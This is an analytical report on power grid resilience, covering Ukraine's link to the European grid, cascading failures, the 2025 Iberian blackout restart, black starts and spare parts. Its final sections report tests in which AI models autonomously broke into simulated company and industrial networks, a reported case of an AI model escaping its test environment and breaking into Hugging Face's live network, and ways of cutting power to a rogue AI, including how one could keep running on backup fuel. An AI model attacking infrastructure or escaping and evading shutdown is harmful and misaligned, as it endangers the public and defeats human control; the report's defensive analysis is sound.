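At first, the European connection mainly brought Ukraine stability rather than energy. New Power's *Ukraine’s electricity network stabilised by emergency synchronisation with European system* explains that the two systems could already exchange power, but Ukraine could not use the European system to stabilise its own supply until they were synchronised. In mid-2022, commercial trade was limited to only 100 megawatts. The connection could not prevent the near-total blackout that November, when strikes on substations broke up the grid inside Ukraine.

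The limit on imports then rose by 400 megawatts, to 2,100 megawatts, for the winter of 2024–25 (ENTSO-E, *European transmission system operators increase electricity export capacity to Ukraine and Moldova*, 2024). In January 2026 it reached 2,450 megawatts, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Maximum capacity for electricity import from EU increases to 2,450 MW* (2026).

Ukraine shares this capacity with Moldova and had 75 percent of it under the previous limit (logos-pres.md's *Capacity of electricity imports to Moldova and Ukraine from the EU increased*). The same share of 2,450 megawatts would be about 1,840 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the 7-gigawatt gap between supply and demand that month. All the small gas-fired units Ukraine had by July 2026 could generate about the same amount.

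European operators set the limit below what the cross-border lines could physically carry. DiXi Group explains that the combined grid must meet the N-1 criterion, and that operators subtract another 250 megawatts because real flows can differ from planned ones. Damage inside Ukraine makes the grid harder to control, so the safe limit can fall just when Ukraine needs more help.

Actual imports can be far below the limit. In June 2025, Ukraine imported 203,800 megawatt-hours and exported more than 237,000 (Ukrinform's *ENTSO-E raises electricity export capacity limit of Ukraine, Moldova to 900MW*). Imports averaged 283 megawatts and exports about 330, so Ukraine was a net exporter that month, which fell between two winters of shortage.

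Price rules can also limit imports. Ukraine caps wholesale electricity prices, so a trader who pays more than the cap in Europe loses money by importing. In October 2026, an expert told RBC-Ukraine that the country could technically import about 2 gigawatts but might not use it all because of the caps. By December, the caps had made imports loss-making or barely profitable in most evening hours, when Ukraine needs them most (RBC-Ukraine). LB.ua (2026) reported forecasts of a winter shortage between 2.57 and 6 gigawatts, of which 2 gigawatts of imports would cover between a third and roughly three-quarters.

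### Power that cannot cross the country

European power enters Ukraine in the west, so the damaged lines that keep western Ukraine's surplus from reaching the east and south also limit how far imports can travel. According to the Center for Economic Strategy, a Ukrainian think tank, this bottleneck is why Ukraine kept exporting electricity during long blackouts in autumn 2026 (Shakhova, 2026, *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid*).

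On November 20, 2026, Russia struck the Western Ukrainian substation, the largest in Europe, according to an unnamed energy official quoted in *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine* (Culverwell, 2026). The 750,000-volt substation carries power from two nuclear and two thermal plants, as well as imports from the EU. The strikes that night forced nuclear plants to reduce their output because the damaged grid could not take all of it.

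The next day, Ukraine more than tripled its electricity imports. On November 22 it stopped exporting. The attack therefore did not cut off imports across the western border, although officials have not said how badly it damaged the substation. Some of the imported power may have gone to the border regions of Lviv, Zakarpattia and Ivano-Frankivsk, which had emergency outages after the strikes and can be supplied without the damaged lines to the east.

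A foreign connection therefore cannot replace generators near critical loads in eastern cities, but it can help those cities indirectly by keeping the frequency steady across whatever part of Ukraine's grid remains connected.

### One failure, two countries

Links between regions spread a failure on January 31, 2026. At 10:42 a.m. in Kyiv, a 400,000-volt line between Romania and Moldova and a 750,000-volt line between western and central Ukraine shut down at the same time, according to the Ukrainian energy minister's statement in *Technical failure causes simultaneous blackouts in Romania, Moldova, and Ukraine* (2026). A cascade followed in Ukraine, and nuclear plants had to reduce their output. Kyiv's metro and water supply stopped, and most districts of Chisinau, the Moldovan capital, lost power (Taha and Jones, *Ukraine, Moldova hit by massive power cuts*, 2026).

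The cause is less clear than the order of events. Moldova's energy ministry blamed frost for the failure of one line section, which coincided with other problems in Ukraine (IntelliNews' *Major blackout hits Moldova after grid failure*). President Zelenskyy said that evening that the causes were under investigation.

Moldova lost power because it operates in a shared block with Ukraine. RFE/RL's *Massive Power Outages Hit Moldova After Ukrainian Grid Failure* reports that the Ukrainian grid failure forced Moldova's entire power system into an emergency disconnection. The two countries also separated from the continental grid, which probably kept the disturbance from spreading further west. About 20 minutes later, operators resynchronized the separated area with the European grid, and neighboring operators helped with the restoration (ENTSO-E's *Power system incident in Ukraine and Moldova*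 (2026)). By evening, all of Ukraine's regions had power again, apart from the scheduled outages already in force (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Denys Shmyhal* (2026)).

If Moldova's grid had been permanently separate, it would have been safe from Ukraine's failure that morning, but Moldova would have needed other ways to cover its own shortages. Ukraine might still have suffered the cascade with a permanently separate grid, because one of the two lines was inside the country, and it would then have had no large neighboring grid to help it recover.

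### Being able to separate and staying separate

A region that can disconnect when its links to other regions become dangerous keeps the benefits of those links until then, whereas a permanently disconnected region gives them up.

Suppose two regions each need 1,000 megawatts and can generate 1,200. An attack removes 400 megawatts of generation from one of them for ten hours. If the regions are permanently separate, the damaged one is 200 megawatts short, and 2,000 megawatt-hours of demand go unmet. If they are linked, the neighbor's spare 200 megawatts covers the gap.

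The link also creates a risk that the attack starts a cascade and blacks out both regions for the whole ten hours, which would leave 20,000 megawatt-hours unserved. If this happens in 5 percent of attacks, the average loss is 1,000 megawatt-hours, half the loss with permanent separation. If switches cut the link in time in 80 percent of cascades, leaving only the damaged region short of power, the average loss drops to 280 megawatt-hours.

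The result changes if the attacker is good at causing cascades. If half of all attacks start one, the average loss is 10,000 megawatt-hours without the switches and 2,800 with them. Permanent separation is then the best option, with a loss of 2,000. In this example, switches that work 80 percent of the time are better than permanent separation only if fewer than about 36 percent of attacks start a cascade.

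These probabilities are invented, and a real attacker would also try to disable or misuse the switches. But the example shows that before cutting a region off permanently, a planner has to find out how likely a cascade is and how reliably the region can disconnect in time.

Permanent separation also has a cost that the example leaves out, because each region would need 200 megawatts more generating capacity to withstand the same attack alone, and would have to maintain it in years without attacks. Linked regions can share their reserves unless an attack hits both at once.

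A region needs enough generation of its own, as well as switches, to separate from its neighbors. Ukraine could run alone in early 2022 because it had spare generating capacity. In January 2026 it could still disconnect from Europe, but staying disconnected for long would have cut off up to 1.8 gigawatts of imports when it was already rationing power. Small generators and batteries make a planned separation less disruptive for a region, even one that hopes to stay connected almost all the time.

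## Restarting and repairing a grid that has broken apart

After a grid breaks apart, an island that is still running can supply the power that plants need to start again if they have shut down, but operators have to keep each weak island running until they can join it to the others. The best recent example of a large restart followed the blackout of April 28, 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. Excessive voltage caused the blackout, not an attack, and most of the equipment remained usable, so the timetable of that restart is closer to a best case than to what operators could expect after a coordinated attack.

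### The first generator

Most large power plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. An engineering contractor quoted in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) said that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to power it. A black start therefore begins with a unit that can start from batteries or a small engine. Hydroelectric plants suit this role well because they need little power to let water into the turbine.

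Portugal's grid operator asked two plants for a black start within ten minutes of the collapse, according to SEP, the association of Polish electrical engineers. One of them, the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant, connected to a nearby substation at 12:45. That start apparently did not last, because ENTSO-E (2025) reports that the two plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Even without an attack, Portugal spent more than three and a half hours without a lasting source of power.

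An attacker could prolong this stage by disabling a country's few self-starting plants. More self-starting units would help, provided they fail independently. If each unit has a 70 percent chance of starting, two units both fail 9 percent of the time, and five all fail about 0.2 percent of the time. The advantage shrinks if the units share a password or a fuel depot. Most small generators cannot help restart the grid, because their inverters need a live grid to follow.

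### A path to larger plants

The first unit sends power through a chosen series of lines and substations, called a cranking path, to a larger plant. Once that plant is running, it can start the next one. Operators have to energize the path in stages because a long line with almost no load on it raises the voltage.

All of Spain's nuclear plants had outside power for their own equipment by 14:46, according to the government's report on the blackout, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*. The first thermal unit connected to the grid at 15:14. Thirteen were running by 21:20 and twenty-one by 23:32.

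Losing one substation can block a cranking path, so operators need alternative routes. False information can also prevent restoration. In DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), Walter Weiss, who ran a restart program at the Pentagon research agency, said that operators may not try to restore an area if their screens show that its dead substation has power.

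An island near a large plant can shorten the path that power travels to restart the plant, but the island also has to supply its own critical load. Suppose an island has 20 megawatts of generation and its hospitals and water pumps use 12. The remaining 8 megawatts cannot start a plant that needs 10. Operators must then cut off some critical users temporarily or wait for help from elsewhere. Planners can avoid this choice by giving the island enough generation to supply its critical load and start the plant at the same time.

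### Adding users in blocks

Generators need some demand to run steadily, so operators connect users early, one block at a time. A block that is too large pulls the frequency down too far. In a 50-hertz island with 100 megawatts of generators and a 5 percent droop, adding 10 megawatts lowers the frequency by 0.25 hertz once it settles. After hours without power, refrigerators, heaters and pumps all start together. A district that normally draws 10 megawatts may briefly draw 20, which would double the drop.

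Spain's first block was 31 megawatts in the border town of Irun, at 13:07. As the islands gained generation, operators could allow larger blocks.

Rooftop solar makes the size of a block harder to predict. Suppose a district uses 10 megawatts and has panels that produce 8. The panels switch back on some minutes after power returns to the line, so the island first has to supply 10 megawatts and then only 2. A small island may collapse when demand drops that much, though a large one can absorb the change.

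Operators had this problem during the Iberian restart, which began on a sunny afternoon. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the final report of ENTSO-E's expert panel, lists uncontrollable renewable generation among the reasons operators struggled to keep islands stable. They also had too little information about what small generators were doing. The panel recommends clear rules for reconnecting small solar systems during a restart. An intruder who controlled many of these systems could deliberately destabilize an island by switching them on or off while it was still weak.

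### Joining the islands

Once the islands are stable, operators synchronize and join them. Spain's restart plans covered seven zones. Operators joined the Duero island to the Basque one at 17:49, more than five hours after the collapse. They had made four more connections by 19:53, the last between Catalonia and the Basque Country.

Joining the islands took about two hours, a small part of the whole restart. Much of Spain still had no power when this was finished. The Spanish government's report gives both 22:30 and 23:32 as the time when about half of demand was back. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had all its substations live by 04:00, and 99.95 percent of supply had returned by 07:00. Starting plants and reconnecting users appears to have taken longer than joining the islands, although the islands also had to grow strong enough before they could be joined.

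A few regional islands therefore add a modest amount of work, but hundreds could add a great deal. Joining islands into one grid takes at least one fewer join than there are islands. If one control room needs 15 minutes for each join, seven islands take an hour and a half and 200 take about 50 hours. Most microgrids would need less attention. They can keep running until the utility's line is live and then synchronize automatically, or, if they lack the equipment for that, shut down for a few minutes and reconnect as ordinary customers.

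Relays can keep a breaker open if the islands on either side are badly matched, but after an attack like the one near Kyiv in 2016, crews would have to check that the relays still worked. Crews would also need to talk to one another, so an attack on telephones could slow a restart even if it didn't affect the power equipment. In Spain and Portugal, voice communication failed at distribution companies and power plants, while the transmission operators' own systems kept working. The expert panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks.

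A spare route can limit the harm from a single fault. At 21:39, a faulty breaker prevented operators from connecting one 400,000-volt line between Spain and Portugal, and the line stayed out for another five hours. But a parallel line had been connected two minutes earlier.

### Help from neighbors, and islands that failed

Power from France reached a Spanish border substation at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and power from Morocco arrived at 13:04. Spain relied first on these connections and later added black starts at its own plants, according to the expert panel's slides, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (ENTSO-E, 2025). Portugal had to begin with two of its own plants because Spain, its only neighbor, had also lost power. At 18:36, Spain began sending power to Portugal over a first line, which sped up the Portuguese restart.

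Many of the islands that Spain tried to start from its own plants failed. Power Magazine lists Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia as areas where operators then had to bring in power from neighboring zones. Islands fed from outside could also fail. Morocco was supplying 100 megawatts to the southern island when the connection tripped at 14:34, and operators had to restart that island.

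Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's about three and a half hours later. EPRG (2026), the University of Cambridge's energy policy research group, calls the restoration relatively quick and notes that many areas had power sooner. By about 5 p.m. on the day of the blackout, Red Eléctrica had announced that power was back in parts of ten Spanish regions.

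The failed islands show that restoration plans should not assume every possible starting point will work. They are weaker evidence against relying on islands that keep their power throughout a blackout. The Balearic Islands were the clearest success of the day. A direct-current cable connects them to the mainland, carrying power without tying the frequencies of the two grids together. When the cable stopped, the islands lost 96.5 megawatts of supply and their frequency fell to 49.009 hertz, just above the level at which European grids start load shedding. Local generators raised the frequency again, and the Spanish government's report records no outages there.

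The cable was live again at 14:13 the next day, almost 26 hours after it had stopped. By then the mainland had recovered nearly all its supply. The Balearic grid therefore protected its own users but did not help restart the mainland grid. An island can do both only if it has spare power and a connection that can deliver it to a dead grid.

### Restarting from small generators

As grids replace fossil fuels, fewer conventional plants remain that can start restoring power after a blackout. Britain has tested whether small generators can do more of this. The £11.7 million Distributed ReStart project demonstrated that batteries, wind and solar can form islands that can re-energize parts of the transmission grid, according to Industrial News' *After Iberia’s blackout, the race to build fault-resilient infrastructure is on*.

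This reverses the usual direction of a restart, in which large plants send power down to the distribution network. A generator or battery that can set voltage and frequency starts a local island, other local sources join it, and the island then sends power up through a transformer to a dead transmission line. The project coordinated this with a new Distribution Restoration Zone Controller and new operating procedures. The controller has to match generation and demand as the island grows, which is difficult when a passing cloud or a newly connected block of users can change the balance in seconds.

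The IEA cites the project as evidence that distributed resources can restart a system after a local or regional blackout. The project is good evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence that it would work after an attack, when batteries may be empty and engineers may not trust their instruments. If many zones used the same model of controller, one flaw could also affect them all. A zone is safer if its staff can also start it by hand, though a small distribution company may not have enough trained people.

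Experience in both Iberia and Britain suggests that for small generators to help a restart, operators must be able to see them, control them and use some of them to form a grid. Thousands of ordinary rooftop systems that reconnect whenever they detect voltage can make a restart harder.

### Practicing a restart under cyberattack

DARPA set up the Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) program in 2016 to develop tools for a black start while hackers are still in the system. The goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. The program ended in 2020 after seven exercises on a purpose-built grid on Plum Island, a closely guarded government site off Long Island, New York.

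The grid had miniature substations and real power lines. Utility volunteers and researchers worked together to build a cranking path and supply a critical building while a team of hackers attacked. Some of the tools measured the state of the grid independently of its control system, and others detected malicious software or gave responders a separate communication network.

Sobczak watched the November 2018 exercise, which used 13,200-volt lines. In its scenario, large parts of the American grid had been without power for a month, and the batteries at plants and substations were empty. Two fictional utilities had to restart, and one had orders to keep power flowing to an old laboratory, Building 257, no matter what. It first restored power to the building by sending workers to operate the switches by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done in 2015.

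One of the organizers' cyberattacks then opened the breakers at all seven low-voltage substations, and the participants had to begin again, as Newman (2018) reported in Wired. The two utilities also had to synchronize their systems while the attacks continued, according to CyberScoop. After a real intrusion, crews may also have to repeat the same steps several times, and every failed attempt uses fuel and battery charge.

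The last exercise, in October 2020, lasted five days and involved three utilities that had to work out how to supply one another. Researchers had operated the tools before, but this time volunteers from utilities and the National Guard did. DARPA reports that the tools could detect threats on the grid, and some have since become commercial products.

These results are evidence that independent sensors and practice help, but DARPA's summary gives no restart times, so it does not show whether the seven-day goal is realistic. The test grid was also tiny, on an island roughly the size of New York's Central Park, and its operators knew an attack was coming. T&D World's *Situational awareness for black start recovery* points out that no group of utilities has yet had to restart after a massive cyberattack without power, telephones or the internet.

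As part of the program, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that builds models of tens of thousands of points on the grid in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. Engineers without their usual software can spend weeks building such models by hand. If a grid has split, operators could use the prototype to check whether an island can support another block of users before connecting them. The result would be wrong if an attacker had falsified the readings used in the model. The US Department of Energy has continued the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

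### Replacing what an attack destroyed

A black start can take hours or days, but replacing a destroyed transformer can take much longer. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order for a particular voltage and power rating, and the wait is often more than a year. The heaviest weigh hundreds of tons, so moving one can require a special railcar or trailer and a survey of the bridges along the way. In Ukraine, much of the equipment dates from Soviet times, which limits the choice of replacements. DiXi Group also cites long manufacturing times for compatible hardware and complicated international purchasing.

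Crews can restore some service sooner with a mobile substation, a transformer and switches mounted on trailers. Because it has to fit on the road, it cannot carry the full load of a major transmission site, but it can replace a small substation or supply the most important users of a larger one. A local island can also supply critical users until the permanent equipment arrives.

DiXi Group concludes that the speed of restoration in Ukraine depended more on standardized equipment than on funding. It says compatible spare parts, mobile substations and nearby warehouses can cut restoration from weeks to days. This is a broad judgment rather than a measured comparison of similar repairs, but the reasoning is sound. A donated transformer is of little use if its voltage or connections do not match the site. Two transformers from Lithuania, whose grid also dates from the Soviet era, were compatible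 with Ukraine's grid and could be installed at once.

Fast repair is even more valuable when the attacker comes back. Suppose a substation works for an average of 30 days after each repair before another strike disables it. It works 59 percent of the time if repairs take 21 days and 88 percent if they take 4. Standard parts that shortened repairs this much would raise its availability by half without preventing any strikes. The calculation assumes that spares never run out, which is unlikely in a long campaign. Crews in Ukraine also lose time to air alerts and restricted access, and better equipment does not remove those delays.

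Small generators have an advantage in repair and restarting. The IEA notes that crews can take damaged solar panels or battery modules offline and replace them without affecting the rest of a site, while a nuclear plant needs lengthy safety procedures before it can restart. But replacing panels at hundreds of sites may take longer than one large repair if crews and vehicles are scarce.

### Identical spares and varied equipment

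Standard equipment is quicker to replace, but it can give an attacker one weakness to exploit at every site that uses it, as the shared devices at the Polish wind and solar farms did. The IEA recommends both standardization and strict separation of computer networks. Engineers can do both by standardizing the heavy equipment and varying how it is accessed.

Suppose a grid has 20 large transformers and an attack destroys two of them at random. If all 20 are interchangeable, two spares are enough to replace any pair. If there are five incompatible types, with four transformers of each, the utility needs five spares to have one of each type. Even then, there is a 16 percent chance that the attack destroys two of the same type and leaves one without a replacement. An attacker who knows the types can choose such a pair. A utility with several incompatible types therefore spends more on spares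 and is less protected against this kind of attack.

The case for variety is stronger for passwords, remote-access devices and control software than for transformers. A transformer's monitoring and cooling controls may have passwords, though its winding does not, so a utility can buy identical transformers and still give each site different credentials and a separate network. Keeping a few tested manual controls may be cheaper than adding another brand of controller.

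If a shared stockpile of spare transformers is kept in one yard, a single strike can destroy all of it. Storing the spares at several sites reduces that risk, and standardization makes this practical because any spare can go to any substation that needs one.

### When a split grid loses more energy

Suppose a grid has a steady demand of 10 gigawatts. If it stays unified, an attack blacks out all of it for 10 hours, and then all the power returns at once. The unserved energy is 10 gigawatts × 10 hours = 100 gigawatt-hours.

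If the grid splits instead, its islands keep supplying 3 gigawatts of load, including all the critical load. Operators need 20 hours to restore the other 7 gigawatts, which also return all at the same time. The unserved energy is 7 × 20 = 140 gigawatt-hours. The split grid leaves more energy unserved, but its hospitals and water pumps never lose power.

The split grid would leave as much energy unserved as the unified grid if its restoration took about 14.3 hours. In general, islands that keep a share *s* of demand on reduce unserved energy only if restoring the rest takes less than 1 / (1 − *s*) times as long as restoring the unified grid. Restoration can therefore take up to 43 percent longer if the islands keep 30 percent of demand on, but only 11 percent longer if they keep 10 percent on.

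Restoring power in stages changes the result. If half of the missing 7 gigawatts returns after 10 hours and the other half after 20, the split grid leaves 105 gigawatt-hours of demand unserved, almost the same as the unified grid. Real restarts are gradual, as Spain's was, so the time when the last user gets power back is a poor measure of the total energy not supplied.

The value of the critical load matters more. Suppose the critical load is 1 gigawatt. The unified grid loses 10 gigawatt-hours of critical supply and 90 of ordinary supply, while the split grid loses 140 of ordinary supply. Splitting is better if a critical gigawatt-hour is worth more than five ordinary ones. The analysis of New York's 1977 blackout implies a much higher ratio. It attributed about 83 percent of direct costs to the loss of essential services, so even if those services made up 10 percent of demand, each unit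 of energy they lost cost about 44 times as much as a unit lost by other users.

This advantage disappears if critical users already have working backup. With 10 hours of diesel at every hospital and pumping station, critical load stays supplied on the unified grid too, and splitting only adds 50 gigawatt-hours of ordinary losses. If destroyed transformers stretch the outage from hours to weeks, the diesel runs out and islands become more valuable, provided their own fuel lasts.

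The 20-hour figure is also an assumption, and it is pessimistic for islands with spare power. If operators could use the islands' live lines to restart the shut-down plants sooner and restore the other 7 gigawatts in 8 hours, the split grid would leave only 56 gigawatt-hours unserved. Spain received similar help from France and Morocco, whose live power reached it within about half an hour. Before relying on islands for the same help, a planner would need to test whether they can start a large plant while still supplying their own critical load.

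## What changes when the attacker is an AI

Past cyberattackers of power grids were short of experts, time and people to carry out the attacks. Those who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 spent more than six months inside three companies' networks and caused a few hours of outages. An AI attacker, whether it serves a hostile government or pursues its own aims, might need far less of all three. These advantages would weaken the protection a grid gets from having many small sites, but they would not give the attacker missiles or stop crews from closing breakers by hand.

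### Why numbers slow down human hackers

Industrial control equipment is specialized, and the expertise and effort needed to attack it have often discouraged hackers, according to security specialists interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). Someone who can break into an office network may not know which command stops a turbine, and the command differs from site to site.

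Suppose a region has 200 generators of 5 megawatts each, with no shared password or other common weakness, and an attacker who studies a site has an even chance of stopping its generator. A team with enough experts to study 20 sites would remove about 50 megawatts. An AI that could study all 200 in the same time would remove about 500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of only 35. Human hackers would need a weakness shared by many sites to remove that much at once, which the AI wouldn't need.

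Varied equipment also protects less if an attacker can learn a new controller in an hour instead of a month. A long, random password used at only one site keeps more of its value, because knowing how turbines work doesn't help anyone guess it.

Ordinary software can already act at many sites in the same second, so timing is the easiest limit on an attacker to remove. The attackers who struck near Kyiv in 2016 had such software but reached far fewer devices than they intended.

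More sites do give defenders more chances to catch an intruder. If each break-in has a 1 percent chance of being discovered and alerting everyone, an attacker who has to enter 20 sites has an 82 percent chance of staying hidden, and one who has to enter 200 has only a 13 percent chance. A region gets this protection only if its sites watch for intruders and tell each other what they find. One of the Polish heating plants attacked in December 2025 at first blamed its own contractors.

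### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

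AISI's test network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models to take control of the Windows computers in the research section and gave them no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

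AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Zero Energy an enterprise network, and the parts that Zorz describes are all business systems, with no industrial control equipment. Despite its name, it does not model a power company. The result is therefore evidence about getting through a company's office computers, where the 2015 attack in Ukraine began, but not evidence that the same models could operate a substation.

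The conditions also favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and, for technical reasons, turned off a Windows security feature. A router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. The lack of a responder probably matters most for a grid, because a company watching its network would have 15 hours to notice an intruder whose work takes that long. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

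At $168 per site, breaking into all 200 generators in the example would cost about $34,000. Real sites would cost more or less than a simulated office network, so the figure only indicates that money may not limit such an attack.

Evading detection may be harder for an AI attacker than breaking in. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though AISI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI released Astra without settling the matter, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level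 goal.

### Tests with industrial controls

AISI has another range, Cooling Tower, that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos failed it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that they got stuck on the office-computer steps that come first, not on the control system, and that a newer Mythos then solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy tests the kind of step that stopped the earlier models, so later models would probably do better at Cooling Tower too, although that is an inference from two different simulations.

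The consulting company Booz Allen used real equipment to build a stand-in for a factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices that included working controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. It told the AI models where the network's sections began and ended but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight attack goals, and in the last test one of them took control of the arm and moved it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*). The rules required a person to approve any physical action. In one run, a model went from the network's outer boundary to acting inside the control section in just over 16 minutes.

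Two details matter for grids. First, one model found a gateway with open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so one break-in reached all of them. Second, some local protection worked, at least for a while. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment itself blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Firewalls slowed the models, but the models often found another route.

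The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, as a skilled engineer could also have done. According to Pogorelec, the difference was speed, since a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Booz Allen sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its test network was a factory, so the result is better evidence about industrial controls in general than about grids.

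*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covers a broader but less realistic test by the security company Frenos. Its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks, but not carry them out. Three models produced a complete plan in about 90 percent of attempts, while three that the researchers considered frontier models did so in only 18 to 32 percent. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect weaker ability or something else, such as refusals to help.

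The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36 percent of attempts. No company can withdraw such a model or restore its safeguards once an attacker has a copy, so even a middling score may be worrying. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could also help hackers develop strategies against the controllers that water utilities use.

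### No AI-directed grid attack on record

As of early December 2026, no AI-directed attack on grid equipment is publicly known, but AI systems have run other intrusions. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in the fall of 2025 and suspected Chinese operations against government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. It also describes a July 2026 case in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the three, the July case is the closest to an AI attacking on its own.

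Dragos reported in May that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several government organizations in Mexico, and that the AI had identified a water-sector system as a possible way into industrial controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those controls, according to Pogorelec. In the Polish attack, a language model probably wrote one of the file-destroying programs, but the attackers used that program against a manufacturer.

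People can shut down small power plants without an autonomous AI. In August 2026, news reports described how suspected Iranian hackers had kept a British plant offline for four days (Zorz (2026), *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The plant was small, and officials said the wider grid was never in danger (Ynet (2026), *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*). *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026) raises the concern that someone could repeat the attack across Britain's many small generators. AI would help attackers most with this repetition. If a hundred such plants were shut down at once, their operators would also compete for the same technicians, so some plants would presumably stay offline for longer than four days.

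### What defenders gain

The skills that help an AI attack a grid also help the grid's owners find its weak points first. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude to reproduce an attack of more than 100 steps on a detailed model of a water treatment plant (PNNL, 2026). Defenders reproduce attacks to see whether a new protection stops them. PNNL estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The team used an AI model from 2025 that is far behind current ones. The three hours cover only reproducing the attack, and a utility still has to fix the weaknesses it finds.

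Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them, particularly at small sites. Sabin notes that many operators lack staff and money, and that testing or upgrading a control system can itself interrupt service. A utility that breaks something by accident blacks out its own customers, while an attacker loses little from the same mistake.

Programs to help operators have begun. Anthropic runs a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which the industrial security company Nozomi Networks has joined. Sabin also mentions efforts by the White House and security organizations to lower operators' costs.

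Defenses designed specifically against AI may work well where owners install them. Booz Allen says its methods cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 percent in testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. The company has an interest in that number. If it is right, a 95 percent cut at every site in the 200-generator region, where the attacker could stop half the generators, would reduce the loss from 500 megawatts to 25. If only half the sites install the defense, the loss is still about 260 megawatts. A grid with thousands of small owners is likely to be closer to this partial coverage.

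AI software that can work with several makes of controller might also make it cheaper to maintain a variety of them. This is speculation, but it would restore some of the protection that an AI attacker takes away.

However skilled it is with software, an AI can't close a breaker that only works by hand, and it can't stop a crew from closing a breaker whose remote control they have disconnected. It could try to mislead the crew, for example by imitating a dispatcher's voice on the telephone or radio. Crews could guard against this with code words or by calling back on a separate system, though this would slow them down somewhat.

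### Cutting off the attacker's electricity

An AI runs on computers that need power, so people could respond to a hostile one by switching off its data centers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, examines three more drastic measures: high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics and power grids; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialized AI programs that would fight the hostile one. Vermeer doubts that existing tools of this kind would work against an AI that had spread around the world. The nuclear explosions and the internet shutdown would also greatly harm the people they were meant to protect.

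Disconnecting particular data centers would do much less harm, if people know which ones to target. A utility can open the breaker on a data center's supply line in seconds, but large data centers usually have batteries for the first minutes and diesel generators with a day or two of fuel. At the usual estimate of a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site burns about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker loads of 30,000 liters. Police could stop the tankers, but if the AI cut its computing to a tenth, a two-day supply would last about 20 days.

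Some data centers have their own power plants. When xAI opened its site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, it ran gas turbines because the grid connection could not yet supply enough power. Opening a utility breaker doesn't shut down such a site, although closing a gas valve would. A data center with solar panels and large batteries would be even harder to cut off from power, and could keep a fraction of its computers running for as long as the equipment lasted.

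A data center that can run without the main grid is a microgrid, and the features that would keep a hospital powered during an attack would also keep an attacking AI running while people respond. If planners give the data center its own line and a manual switch outside its fence, operators can disconnect it without cutting power to the hospital. Ukrainian cities have similarly built separate lines so that small generators supply only critical loads. If a data center and a clinic share an island, disconnecting the data center may also cut power to the clinic.

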